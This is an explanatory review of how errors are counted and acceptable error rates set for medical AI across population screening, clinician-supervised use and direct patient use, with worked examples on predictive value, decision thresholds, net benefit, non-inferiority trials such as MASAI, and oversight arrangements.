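# Error and Oversight Standards for Medical AI in Screening, Clinical Use and Direct Patient Use

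## What are the three settings, and how are errors counted?

Medical AI is software that uses patterns learned from data to detect, diagnose, predict or treat illness. Some programs do only one task, such as scoring one kind of X-ray. Others run on general language models, the technology behind chatbots, and will answer almost any medical question. The accuracy that regulators and health services require, and how closely a clinician has to check the software, depend largely on where people use it. Three settings cover most of the field: population screening, use by trained health workers, and direct use by patients.

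### One product from each setting

Population screening means testing people who have no symptoms. A typical AI product for screening reads mammograms, the breast X-rays that screening programmes offer to healthy women every few years. The software scores how suspicious each image looks and sends the score to the programme's radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images. The woman normally gets only the result, which either gives her the all-clear or asks her to come back for more tests. She cannot tell whether the result is right because she feels well in either case.

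The World Health Organization's handbook for policy-makers, *A short guide to cancer screening* (2022), describes screening as a pathway in which the test is only one step. In breast screening, the programme refers women with abnormal results for diagnosis, invites the others back after a set interval, and collects data on outcomes to find the cancers it missed. Diagnostic tests therefore identify a false alarm fairly soon, but a missed cancer may go undetected until the woman finds a lump or returns for her next mammogram.

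Most software for trained health workers is clinical decision support, which gives recommendations to a professional who makes the decision. One example is a hospital alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Meeting the Moment*, a paper on diagnostic AI from the US National Academy of Medicine, describes tools that search the electronic health record for early signs of sepsis. The people tested are already patients, and many are visibly ill. A nurse or doctor sees the alert, goes to the bedside, and either starts treatment or dismisses the warning. They are well placed to notice a false alarm because they have some training and can check the patient and the chart. A missed case is harder to notice because no alert appears. A nurse in a rural clinic who types a child's symptoms into a tablet and reads a suggested treatment is in much the same position, though often with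 no doctor nearby to ask.

In direct use by patients, the person tested also sees the output and has to act on it. For example, someone with stomach pain describes it to a symptom chatbot, which advises rest, an appointment or the emergency department. That person may not know which details matter, and so may not notice if the chatbot never asks about them. No one else may ever learn what the advice was. A smartwatch that warns of an irregular heartbeat also belongs in this setting, although the wearer may feel well, as in screening. Unlike in a screening programme, no one refers wearers who get a warning for diagnosis, or follows up those who don't, unless the maker or a health service has arranged it.

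### Missed cases and false alarms

Software that sorts people into "flagged" and "cleared" can miss a case by clearing someone who has the condition (a false negative), or raise a false alarm by flagging someone who doesn't have it (a false positive). The table below shows both errors for 1,000 women at a screening clinic, using invented, round figures.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
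| Have cancer | 9 | 1 (missed case) | 10 |
| Do not have cancer | 99 (false alarms) | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of the tested group that has the condition, here 10 in 1,000, or 1%. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, here 9 of 10, or 90%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the test clears, here 891 of 990, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition, here 9 of 108, or about 8%.

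So a test that is right nine times out of ten, for the sick and the healthy alike, is wrong for eleven of every twelve women it flags. Healthy women outnumber those with cancer 99 to 1, so a small error rate among the healthy produces more flags than a high success rate among the sick. If the same software, with the same sensitivity and specificity, is used in a hospital clinic where 200 of every 1,000 patients have the disease, it flags 180 people correctly and 80 wrongly, and its positive predictive value rises to 69%. But an all-clear is less reassuring there, because about 1 in 37 cleared patients has the disease (20 of 740), compared with 1 in 892 cleared women at the screening clinic. A claim that a product is "90% accurate" therefore means little unless we know how common the disease is among the people it will test.

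The developer or the health service can also trade one kind of error for the other. Most such software produces a score and flags a case when the score is above a set level, called the operating threshold. Raising the threshold in the screening example might cut sensitivity to 80% and raise specificity to 95%. False alarms would fall from 99 to about 50, but the software would miss two cancers instead of one. No threshold eliminates both errors unless the software separates the sick from the healthy perfectly, and WHO tells policy-makers that there are no perfect screening tests. It recommends that they have an agreed policy on which test values count as positive.

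The two errors cause different harms. According to WHO, a false alarm leads to anxiety, a heavier load on diagnostic services that may already be stretched, and needless investigations that carry their own risks (a colonoscopy can perforate the bowel). A missed case delays diagnosis, partly because a patient or doctor who trusts the all-clear may ignore later symptoms. Screening also leads to overdiagnosis. Some of the nine cancers found would never have troubled the women who had them, yet all nine women will be offered treatment. An English leaflet reproduced in the WHO guide estimates that overdiagnosis affects about 3 in every 200 women who attend screening every three years from the age of 50 up to their 71st birthday. Neither the table nor any measure of accuracy can reveal overdiagnosis, because the test was correct in each of those cases.

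Every one of these counts depends on knowing who had the condition. Flagged people get further tests, which in most cases show whether they had it, but cleared people usually do not. An evaluator can therefore learn how many cases were missed only by following the cleared people for months or years. Screening programmes have registers for this purpose, but the makers of a symptom chatbot may have no way of finding out what happened to the users it told to stay at home.

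Hospital alerts are also hard to score because staff act on them. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) explains that if an alert prompts staff to treat a patient early and the patient never deteriorates, the correct alert looks like a false alarm in the record. The software then appears to get worse when its alerts help patients. The paper therefore separates real use from "silent deployment", in which the software runs in the background and nobody sees its output. Silent deployment shows how well the scores match what happens to patients, but not whether patients do better once staff act on the scores.

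### Errors in free-text advice

A chatbot's reply cannot be counted simply as flagged or cleared, because it may contain a dozen statements, most of them true, and still be dangerous. Poursoltan and colleagues list factual errors, omissions and unsupported statements among the things to look for in generated text. For example, a reply about a headache might fail to mention the patient's blood thinner. Unsupported statements include fabrications, such as an invented dose or an examination that never took place.

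Advice can also be wrong about urgency. Under-triage means advising less urgent care than the patient needs, as when a chatbot tells someone with a heart attack to see a doctor next week. Over-triage means advising more urgent care than the patient needs. In free text, these are the closest equivalents to a missed case and a false alarm, but they also vary in size because urgency has several grades and advice can be wrong by one grade or by three.

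Evaluators count such errors by comparing the text with a reference answer or by having reviewers, sometimes a second language model, mark it against a list of criteria. The error count depends on which criteria are listed. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* (Liu and Liu, 2026) cites PatientAgentBench, a benchmark on which patient-facing systems completed 93% to 100% of their tasks but scored between 32% and 88% on triage quality. The reference answer can also be wrong. Poursoltan and colleagues describe a study in which AI and human staff extracted the same quality measures from hospital records, and nearly half of the discrepancies between them were human mistakes.

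Some errors become visible only when several outputs are considered together. Liu and Liu give the hypothetical example of a patient who is travelling when a blood test is due. The patient takes warfarin, a blood thinner whose effect must be checked regularly. An AI agent (a system that carries out a series of actions by itself) reschedules the test, continues the usual dose, reports that the last result was fine and closes the task. A reviewer could defend each step, but closing the task may have removed the only reminder. If the test then never happens, there is no event for anyone to detect. Marking replies one at a time can therefore undercount omissions.

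### How much a clinician is involved

Between the software's error and the patient there may or may not be a clinician. The arrangements differ by degree:

- A clinician decides, with the AI's output as one piece of advice among others. The sepsis alert works this way.
- A clinician approves each output before it takes effect. The software drafts a reply to a patient's message, for instance, and a nurse edits and sends it.
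- The output takes effect at once, and a clinician audits a sample afterwards, along with any cases that the software has passed on as doubtful.
- No clinician is involved, unless the patient decides to go and see one.

The approval arrangement is usually called "clinician in the loop", or "human in the loop" outside medicine. Poursoltan and colleagues use the term for the advisory arrangement as well, since in both a person reviews the output before anything happens. In the advisory arrangement, the clinician weighs the output as an opinion, while in the approval arrangement, the clinician accepts or corrects a finished answer. This difference may matter for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Supervision after the fact is called "human on the loop", which Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, consider suitable for low-risk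 systems.

Poursoltan and colleagues define the human in the loop as a member of the health system's staff, never the patient. A patient who judges whether to follow a chatbot's advice therefore does not count as the human in the loop. They also point out that checking every reply before it reaches the patient may not be feasible in a live conversation, because no clinician is present. Oversight then depends on whether the system hands over to a person when it should.

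"Autonomous AI" usually means a system whose output takes effect without a clinician reviewing that case, which covers both the sample audit and the arrangement with no clinician at all. The American Medical Association (AMA) uses "autonomous" differently in the code set American doctors use to report their services. Under the AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, which an AMA panel revised in May 2026, software is autonomous if it reaches a clinical interpretation by itself, whatever happens next. At level I, a physician must still accept or reject the software's recommendation. At level II, the software must leave a reasonable opportunity to stop the action beforehand. At level III, the software starts managing the patient automatically and continues unless a physician steps in. Level I software is therefore autonomous under the AMA's definition but not in the usual sense, because a physician must review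 each recommendation.

Most current systems are largely supervised. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026), based on interviews with 20 developers, implementers and users of health-care agents, found that these agents work under near-total human oversight, regardless of how they are marketed.

### Intended use, and how one model ends up in several settings

The maker chooses one of these arrangements when it states the product's intended use; none is a property of the model itself. The statement covers what the product is for, whom it is used on and who uses it. Regulators apply their rules, and assign a risk class, on the basis of this statement. Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) prefers the term "intended purpose", and its *Crafting an intended purpose* locates it in the labelling, the instructions and the promotional materials. Guidance for developers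 from the NHS, the British public health service, asks for four elements: the structure and function of the device, the intended population, the intended user and the intended environment. It adds that the MHRA reads these broadly, as an objective observer would. A chatbot labelled "for education only" but advertised as a way to find out whether chest pain is serious would probably not count as an educational product.

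Changing any one of the last three elements can move a model from one setting to another. A model that reads mammograms of healthy women in a screening programme could also be used in a hospital clinic for women who have found a lump. The software and type of image are the same, but in the clinic the prevalence of cancer is many times higher and a doctor has already examined the patient. This was true of medical tests long before AI. *Screening and Diagnostic Testing*, a textbook chapter from Oregon State University, notes that screening and diagnosis often use the same tests in different contexts.

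Language models move between settings even more easily. One model can edit a surgeon's leaflet, draft replies for a nurse to approve, and answer patients directly. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, a review of AI in surgical consent, therefore sorts systems by function rather than technology. Its five levels range from behind-the-scenes editing to influencing treatment, and they are based partly on whether anyone can correct an error before it reaches the patient. A model can also end up outside its intended setting without anyone deciding that it should. MHRA's *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* warns that AI systems may have capabilities beyond what their makers validated, which raises the risk of unintended use. For example, a chatbot tested only on asthma education will still answer a question about chest pain.

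| | Population screening | Use by trained health workers | Direct use by patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Mammogram reader | Sepsis alert | Symptom chatbot, smartwatch warning |
| People tested | Healthy people, few with the condition | Patients, many of them ill | Anyone who asks or wears the device |
| Who sees the output | Radiologists | Nurse or doctor | The patient |
| Who can notice a false alarm | The diagnostic clinic | The clinician at the bedside | A clinician, if the patient goes to one |
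| Who can notice a missed case | Often nobody until symptoms or the next round | A clinician who suspects it independently | Often nobody until the patient gets worse |
| What happens after a flag | Referral for further tests | Examination, then treatment or dismissal | The patient decides whether to seek care |

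## How is an acceptable error rate worked out?

No accuracy figure is good enough for every use of medical AI. A health service has to consider how common the condition is, how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm, and what care people would get without the software.

### One test in two populations

Suppose 100,000 people take the test from the earlier example, which has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. In a screening programme where 0.6% of them have the disease, the test finds 540 of the 600 people who are ill and misses 60. It also wrongly flags 9,940 of the 99,400 healthy people, so only about 5% of the people it flags are ill. In the earlier hospital clinic, where 20% have the disease, the same test would find 18,000 cases, miss 2,000 and raise 8,000 false alarms, so 69% of the people it flags would be ill.

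A prevalence of 0.6% is realistic for breast screening, but in real programmes far more than 5% of the women called back have cancer. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a review, gives figures between 15% and 34% for Denmark, Sweden and Germany. The share is higher because mammogram readers flag few healthy women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a specificity of 98.5% in both groups of MASAI, a Swedish trial that compared AI-supported reading with ordinary reading. At that specificity, the test in the example would raise about 1,490 false alarms instead of 9,940.

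Raising the example's sensitivity to 95% would find 30 more cases, while raising its specificity to 95% would spare 4,970 people a false alarm. The 30 cases may still matter more, since a missed cancer is much worse than a needless second appointment, but someone has to decide how much worse before choosing between the two improvements.

### How much worse is a miss than a false alarm?

Doctors faced this problem long before AI, whenever they had to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis was uncertain. Pauker and Kassirer, in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), proposed using a decision threshold, the probability of disease above which it is better to act than to hold back. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the derivation. Let p be the probability that a person is ill. Acting, whether by treating the person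 or by ordering more tests, brings a benefit B if the person is ill and does harm H if the person is healthy. The expected benefit is p × B, and the expected harm is (1 − p) × H. They are equal when

p = 1 / (1 + B/H)

and acting is worthwhile at any higher probability. A patient whom the test misses loses the benefit B, so B/H is also the number of false alarms that are as bad as one miss. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/10, or 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%.

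The decision threshold is a probability, and the operating threshold is a score on the software's own scale. A health service that has chosen a decision threshold of 10% would set the software to flag everyone whose score corresponds to a risk of 10% or more. This works only if the scores match real risks. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) imagine dividing a prostate cancer model's predictions by ten. The model still ranks patients in the right order, but it gives a 4% prediction for a man whose risk is 40%, so he declines a biopsy he should have had.

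The ratio of harms has to come from medical judgment, and doctors disagree about it. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) discusses a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, which helps surgeons choose between conservative and more extensive surgery. The usual recommendation is a threshold of 10%, which accepts up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each necessary one. But clinicians from different countries considered thresholds from 5% to 40% reasonable. A 5% threshold accepts up to 19 unnecessary operations per necessary one and a 40% threshold accepts up to one and a half, so the clinicians differed more than tenfold in how they weighed the two errors.

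Part of the disagreement may come from differences in treatment after diagnosis, because the value of finding a case depends on the treatment that follows. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg give the example of a drug that causes a serious side effect in 1% of people who take it. If a heart attack is as bad as the side effect and the drug prevents a tenth of heart attacks, it is worth giving to people whose heart attack risk is above 10%. If it prevents a fifth, the threshold falls to 5%. By the same reasoning, a district that cannot treat most of the cancers it finds should accept fewer false alarms per cancer found than a district that can.

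Patients' values also matter, so Djulbegovic and colleagues add a term to the formula for how heavily a particular patient weighs the harms of treatment. They also report that the original model was never widely used in practice, because its thresholds often seem implausibly far from the ones doctors use. This gap could mean that doctors decide badly, or that the formula leaves out things they care about. Another approach is to ask people directly what accuracy they would accept, as a Swedish survey did.

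### Net benefit

A threshold for one patient can also serve to judge a test used on thousands. Vickers and Elkin, in *Decision curve analysis* (2006), introduced a method that subtracts the harm of false alarms from the benefit of the cases found:

net benefit = true positives/n − false positives/n × p/(1 − p)

Here n is the number of people tested and p is the decision threshold. The last fraction works like an exchange rate that converts false alarms into cases. At a threshold of 1% each false alarm costs 1/99 of a case, and at 10% it costs 1/9. For the screening programme above:

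- At p = 1%, net benefit is 0.0054 − 0.0994 × 1/99, or about +0.0044.
- At p = 10%, net benefit is 0.0054 − 0.0994 × 1/9, or about −0.0056.

The positive result is equivalent to finding 440 cases per 100,000 people with no false alarms. The negative result means the programme does more harm than good, because testing nobody has a net benefit of zero. Net benefit changes sign at a threshold of about 5%, where one miss counts as much as roughly 18 false alarms. People who agree on all the facts about this test can therefore disagree about whether to use it, because they weigh misses against false alarms differently.

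A test also has to do better than sending everyone straight to the follow-up examination. The table compares the net benefit of the two options, in cases per 100,000 people.

| Decision threshold | Option | Screening (0.6% ill) | Clinic (20% ill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (a miss counts as 99 false alarms) | Follow up flagged people only | +440 | +17,919 |
| 1% | Follow up everyone | −404 | +19,192 |
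| 10% (a miss counts as 9 false alarms) | Follow up flagged people only | −564 | +17,111 |
| 10% | Follow up everyone | −10,444 | +11,111 |

In the clinic, at a threshold of 1%, it is better to examine everyone than to use the test, because the 2,000 cases the test misses outweigh the examinations it avoids. In screening, the same weighting favours the test. So a developer cannot show that 90% sensitivity is enough by pointing to another setting where it was. Van Calster and colleagues make a similar point about demands for "at least 90% sensitivity", which can imply very different trade-offs depending on specificity and prevalence. They find no basis for such demands in decision theory.

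They are equally wary of setting a minimum AUC (area under the curve), the most common overall measure of accuracy. The AUC is the probability that the software gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with the disease than to one without it. It runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. It ignores how bad each error is, so even a high AUC cannot show that a product is useful.

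Net benefit counts every missed case as equally bad, and in its basic form it leaves out the cost and trouble of running the test. Vickers and colleagues point out that, in classical decision theory, the best choice is the option with the highest expected value, even if its advantage is small and statistically uncertain. Regulators and screening programmes usually want more assurance before they change established care, so they fix a standard in advance and require a study to meet it.

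### Three ways to fix a standard

An absolute performance goal is a number that the product must reach, such as a minimum sensitivity, however well or badly anyone else performs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, discusses such targets in *Design Considerations for Pivotal Clinical Investigations for Medical Devices* (2013). RegDesk, a company that tracks device regulation, summarises one strict version, the "objective performance criterion", as a pass-or-fail figure taken from earlier studies or patient registries. An advantage of these targets is that the study needs no comparison group. Developers of AI for eye screening have used goals of this kind. But RegDesk adds that few validated criteria exist, because a technology has to be fairly mature before there is enough data to set one. Whoever sets the target for a new type of AI therefore has little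 past data to base it on.

A non-inferiority standard allows a new method to be worse than an existing one by up to a small set amount, called the non-inferiority margin. MASAI's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. The margin was 20%. Gommers and colleagues found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. With so few cancers, chance could have changed that ratio considerably. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data were compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more. The AI passed because 1.18 is below the limit of 1.20, but it would have failed with a margin of 15%.

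A 20% increase from 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women would mean about 35 more per 100,000. Whether the radiologists' time that AI saves would justify that increase is not a statistical question. It was less pressing in MASAI because the best estimate favoured AI, and sensitivity was also higher with it (80.5% against 73.8%). A product with an interval-cancer ratio of 1.05 and a narrower confidence interval could pass the same test while probably being worse than the care it replaced. Margins can also compound, so if each new product only has to come within 20% of the previous one, two replacements could raise interval cancers by 44%.

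The third standard is improvement on the care people would otherwise get. Vickers and colleagues illustrate it with PSA, a blood marker for prostate cancer. Urologists routinely offer a biopsy to men with a high PSA, so a new model for these men has to do better than a biopsy for everyone. A model for men with a low PSA, who normally get no biopsy, has to do better than biopsying none of them. In a district without a radiologist, the alternative to AI that reads X-rays is no reading at all. The AI could therefore be clearly worse than a specialist and still help, provided that someone can examine and treat the people it flags.

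### How the comparator changes the verdict

In the screening example, whether the software passes depends on what it is compared with. At a threshold of 1%, its net benefit was 440 cases per 100,000 people. A hypothetical specialist with 95% sensitivity and 97% specificity would have a net benefit of 540, and an ordinary clinician with 75% sensitivity and 90% specificity would have one of about 350. The software therefore passes when compared with the clinician but not with the specialist. It also passes where there is no reader, because the alternative there has a net benefit of zero.

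Real evaluations show the same dependence. *ESR Essentials*, recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a review of 16 studies of AI that reads breast images. In reader studies, where radiologists interpret a set of images for research, the AI did better on standard digital mammograms, with an average AUC of 0.87 against the radiologists' 0.81. When researchers compared AI with the readings radiologists had made during actual screening, the two performed about equally. Radiologists may do worse in reader studies because the conditions are artificial. If so, an AI that outperforms them in these studies may not do so in practice.

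Even trials in live screening programmes can have different comparators. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of research from 2015 to 2025, covers three prospective studies. MASAI compared AI-supported reading with two radiologists, the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD replaced one of two radiologists with AI, and the Korean study AI-STREAM gave AI to radiologists who would otherwise read alone. The review calculates a combined detection rate that is 13% higher with AI, but advises readers not to use this figure because the studies were designed to answer different questions. For example, an improvement over a single radiologist in Korea does not show that the AI would match two radiologists in Sweden.

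### When the more accurate algorithm clears fewer patients

A standard can also apply to only some of the software's decisions. *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2026) proposes a method called SA-ROC (safety-aware receiver operating characteristic). The health service first chooses how reliable the software must be when it clears a patient and when it flags one. It might require that 99% of cleared patients are healthy and 95% of flagged patients are ill. The method then uses past cases to find the scores at which the software meets each requirement. This divides patients into those the software may clear by itself, those it may flag by itself, and those with scores in between, in a "gray zone" reserved for human review. The size of the gray zone indicates how much work the software leaves for radiologists,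 and stricter requirements make it larger.

The researchers applied the method to two commercial, FDA-cleared mammography algorithms, using 1,000 mammograms. The first algorithm was better by the usual measure, with an AUC of 0.928 against 0.882, and it also left fewer cases for human review at moderate requirements. But under the strictest requirement, which allowed no cancers among the cleared cases, the first algorithm could clear 167 cases and the second 290.

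Kim and colleagues describe the first algorithm as "operationally less safe" for this kind of screening. It was less able to clear healthy women without also clearing someone with cancer, although neither algorithm missed any cancers under the zero-miss rule. This difference may not show up in the AUC, which averages over every pairing of a sick person with a healthy one. A few cancers with very low scores hardly change that average, but under a zero-miss rule the lowest-scoring cancer alone determines how many women the software may clear.

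That also makes the result fragile. The dataset contained 400 cancers, and one more with an unusually low score could have moved the cutoff and changed the count for either algorithm. The researchers acknowledge that thresholds near 100% rest on very few cases and may be unstable. The mix of patients was artificial too, as 40% of the mammograms showed cancer. This matters because the method defines reliability as the share of cleared patients who are healthy, which depends on prevalence. One policy the researchers illustrate for high-volume screening requires reliability of at least 99%. In a real programme where 0.6% of women have cancer, software could meet that requirement by clearing everyone without analysing any images, since 99.4% of the women are healthy. The study is good evidence that a higher AUC does not guarantee safer automation, but a screening programme could not adopt its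 cutoffs.

Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *TRUST*, deal more directly with the shortage of cases. They calculate an upper limit, with 99% confidence, on the share of cancers among the mammograms that their software dismisses. The limit is looser when there are fewer cases. They trained the software on American and Australian images and tested it on images from a Canadian screening programme. It could dismiss about 13% of cases when they aimed to keep 98% of cancers for human review, and about 20% when they aimed for 95%. The Canadian data included 149 cancers, so the lower target would mean missing four or five more cancers.

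### What averages hide

An overall error rate can be low even when most of the errors affect the patients they harm most. *Act or Defer*, from Harvard's Zitnik Lab, warns that errors can be concentrated among the patients the software selects for action. The lab's method therefore caps the share of false calls among those patients and defers the rest.

Rare, severe errors are especially hard to see in an average. If software makes a particular dangerous mistake once in 10,000 uses, a study of 1,000 patients has about a 90% chance of missing it. Finding no such mistakes in 1,000 patients excludes, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3 per 1,000. A rate of 3 per 1,000 would still affect 300 people in a programme of 100,000. Ordinary misses also differ in severity, so Gommers and colleagues reported the types of interval cancer as well as their number. The AI group had 75 invasive cancers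 against 89 in the other group, and 38 tumours above the smallest size category against 48. These counts are too small to prove a difference, but they give some reassurance that the AI did not prevent many harmless misses while adding a few lethal ones.

Averages also hide differences between groups of patients. Diagnostic Imaging (2026), a trade publication, reports that sensitivity in MASAI was 71.1% for women with extremely dense breasts, compared with 80.5% for all women who had AI-supported reading. The AI would meet an absolute goal of 75% overall but not for these women. But ordinary reading found only 60% of cancers in this group, so these women gained more from the AI than women overall. Withholding it from them because it missed the goal would leave them worse off.

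Errors can also be correlated. If a hundred hospitals run the same version of a program that consistently overlooks one type of tumour, they will all miss it until somebody notices and corrects the fault. This can happen even if the program's average error rate equals that of radiologists, who differ in what they tend to overlook.

Human review corrects such mistakes only if the reviewer tends to miss different cases from the AI. In the screening example, the software missed 60 people. A second reader with 90% sensitivity would find 54 of them if the reader's mistakes were unrelated to the software's, and none if the same cases were difficult for both. Evaluators therefore have to measure the error rate after review, because multiplying the two miss rates may greatly underestimate it.

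Mammography data suggest that AI and radiologists miss many of the same cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares an older and a newer version of one commercial product. The newer version gave its highest suspicion score to 93.5% of the cancers detected at screening, up from 87.1%, but to only 44.5% of interval cancers, which the radiologists had not detected, compared with 45.0% for the older version. Some interval cancers were probably not visible at screening, so no reader could have found them. Even so, the upgrade only improved detection of cancers that radiologists already find.

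## Why might one setting deserve a stricter standard than another?

The calculations so far assumed that every false alarm does the same harm, whoever receives it. Many arguments for a stricter standard in one setting involve rejecting that assumption. They depend on whether the person asked for the test, whether anyone can catch a mistake, and what care the person would get without the software.

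### Testing people who did not ask

A woman who goes to her doctor with a lump needs an answer, and an imperfect test may be the best way to get one. A screening programme approaches healthy women it could have left alone. If it wrongly calls one of them back, it causes her worry, and perhaps a biopsy, that she would otherwise have avoided. The programme therefore seems to owe these women stronger proof that testing does more good than harm.

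Wilson and Jungner (1968), in *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease*, a book commissioned by WHO, drew up ten criteria that screening experts still cite. The disease should be important, with a recognisable early stage and a course that doctors understand. There should be an accepted treatment, facilities for diagnosis and treatment, and an agreed policy on whom to treat. The test should be suitable and acceptable to the population, the cost should be in proportion to other medical spending, and the search for cases should be continuous. Only "suitable" bears directly on accuracy, and Wilson and Jungner give no figure for it. The book also repeats a warning from earlier public health papers that large numbers of fruitless referrals can harm the public and its relations with health agencies.

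This argument supports strictness about false alarms more than about missed cases. If a screening programme misses a woman's cancer, she is usually no worse off than if it had not invited her, unless the all-clear leads her to ignore a symptom. But if AI replaces a radiologist who would have seen the cancer, she loses protection she already had.

The argument can also lead to double counting. Healthy people far outnumber the sick in screening, so a net benefit calculation already includes many more false alarms there than in a clinic. An even stricter standard makes sense only if each false alarm weighs more because the person never asked for the test. Suppose a health service considers a missed cancer 30 times as bad as a false alarm. The screening test in the earlier example, with 540 cancers found and 9,940 false alarms per 100,000 people, then has a net benefit of about 209 cases. If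 the service counts each false alarm double because the programme imposed it, net benefit falls to about −123, and the programme does more harm than good. Someone who thinks causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it might accept the doubling, while someone who cares only about total outcomes would not. The case for doubling is weaker if the invitation explains the risks, because attendance is voluntary.

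Infectious diseases are different because testing also protects other people. Wilson and Jungner note that health services first used mass chest X-rays mainly to control the spread of tuberculosis, and that the health of the person tested was a secondary aim. For worm infections that almost everyone in an area has, they suggest treating the whole population without testing, even though a few healthy people would take a drug they don't need.

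*Screening criteria over the past 40 years* (Andermann et al., 2008) reviewed how later authors had extended the list, largely in response to genetic screening. The newer criteria include evidence that the programme works, quality assurance, informed choice, fair access, and benefits that outweigh the harms overall. For AI, they imply that a programme should keep measuring errors after it installs the software. They still set no maximum error rate, and critics have called such criteria too vague to apply consistently.

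### When a trained user can catch the mistake

The argument for leniency in clinical use is that software may be allowed more errors if a professional will correct some of them. Suppose an alert misses 10% of cases and staff independently notice half of these. Together, the software and staff then miss 5% of cases, the same as unsupervised software that misses 5%. If staff notice none of the missed cases, there is no reason for leniency. If they also dismiss some correct warnings, more cases may be missed than if the software had worked alone.

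Health professionals doubt that clinicians' checking of AI is reliable. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare's *Research Engagement Report* describes British focus groups with 117 participants from 31 organisations. Participants warned that clinicians may trust AI too much under time pressure, that less experienced staff may not feel able to challenge it, and that long reliance on it may erode clinicians' skills. If those skills erode, an allowance based on how well clinicians check AI today will be too generous later.

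Dermatologists' views about their own tools don't fit this argument either. In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, Partridge, Janda and colleagues (2025) received 122 replies from Australian specialists and trainees, a response rate of 16.2%. For software that supports a dermatologist's diagnosis, 52% wanted an error rate at least as low as the best dermatologist's. For melanoma screening by non-specialist health workers, 38% wanted this, and 48% would accept average performance or somewhat better.

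Based on both arguments so far, we would expect the opposite, since screening involves healthy people and non-specialists are less able to catch mistakes. The answers may depend on what the software is being compared with. Software that matches an average dermatologist offers little to a dermatologist, but it could be a large improvement on a nurse's unaided judgment. The low response rate makes the exact percentages unreliable, but it is less of a problem for the difference between them because the same people answered both questions.

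### When the patient has nobody else to ask

A patient who consults a chatbot alone may have no one to correct its mistakes. That is a reason for a strict standard, but the case for leniency is stronger if the patient has no other source of care.

About one in seven people in the UK have used a chatbot for health advice instead of seeing a GP (a family doctor). According to King's Health Partners (2026), a quarter of them did so because they were waiting too long for NHS services. The others did not give waiting as a reason, so for many of them it may be right to compare the chatbot with an appointment they could have had. For someone who lives a day's journey from a clinic, it may be right to compare it with a relative's opinion or with no advice at all.

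The same error rate may be an improvement for a patient with no doctor nearby and a step down for a patient who has one, and the maker usually can't tell these users apart. Poor access to care is a better reason to tolerate some missed cases, which might have gone undiagnosed anyway, than to tolerate false alarms. A needless trip to hospital might take a city patient an afternoon but cost a rural patient a week's wages.

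### What the ethical frameworks require

Medical ethics usually relies on four principles, which the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out in 1979: respect for autonomy, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), beneficence (doing good) and justice. Non-maleficence favours fewer false alarms among healthy people and beneficence favours fewer missed cases, which require opposite changes to the operating threshold. Because the principles have no fixed order of priority, they can't determine where the threshold should be. Autonomy implies that people should know when AI is involved and how often it errs. An adult who knows this and prefers a chatbot to a three-week wait has a reasonable claim to use it, but few users have this information. Justice requires attention to errors in each group of patients and to people who will get no care if the standard keeps the software off the market.

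*AI principles proposed by select organizations* lists the six principles for health AI that WHO published in 2021: human autonomy; well-being, safety and the public interest; transparency; responsibility and accountability; inclusiveness and equity; and responsiveness and sustainability. Autonomy includes the principle that humans should stay in control of medical decisions, so it applies to oversight as well as consent. WHO also expects developers to meet regulators' requirements for safety and accuracy in a well-defined use, which leaves regulators to set any numerical limit on errors.

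A general chatbot has no well-defined use. In 2024 WHO added guidance on large multimodal models, which accept text, images and other inputs. The guidance discusses use by patients separately from diagnosis and clinical care, and warns of false or incomplete statements and of automation bias. It recommends that governments have an agency assess and approve such models for health care, and that independent auditors examine them after release if they are used on a large scale. It, too, sets no acceptable error rate. WHO, the FDA and the European Union recommend keeping a clinician in the loop (BMJ, 2026). But a patient who consults a chatbot at home usually does so without a clinician.

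The philosopher Alex John London and three co-authors look beyond the model. McCradden, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare*, compare AI to a drug, which can cure, do nothing or kill depending on the dose, the schedule and the patient. They call the tool together with the knowledge and practices needed to use it well an "intervention ensemble", and they want evaluators to test the whole ensemble. It has six elements:

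- a use case that explains how the system should benefit patients or the health service
- the task, and how its output enters clinical decisions
- performance thresholds, judged against the relevant alternatives
- performance in different groups of patients
- the conditions for use, and the limits beyond which performance is likely to fall
- monitoring after deployment

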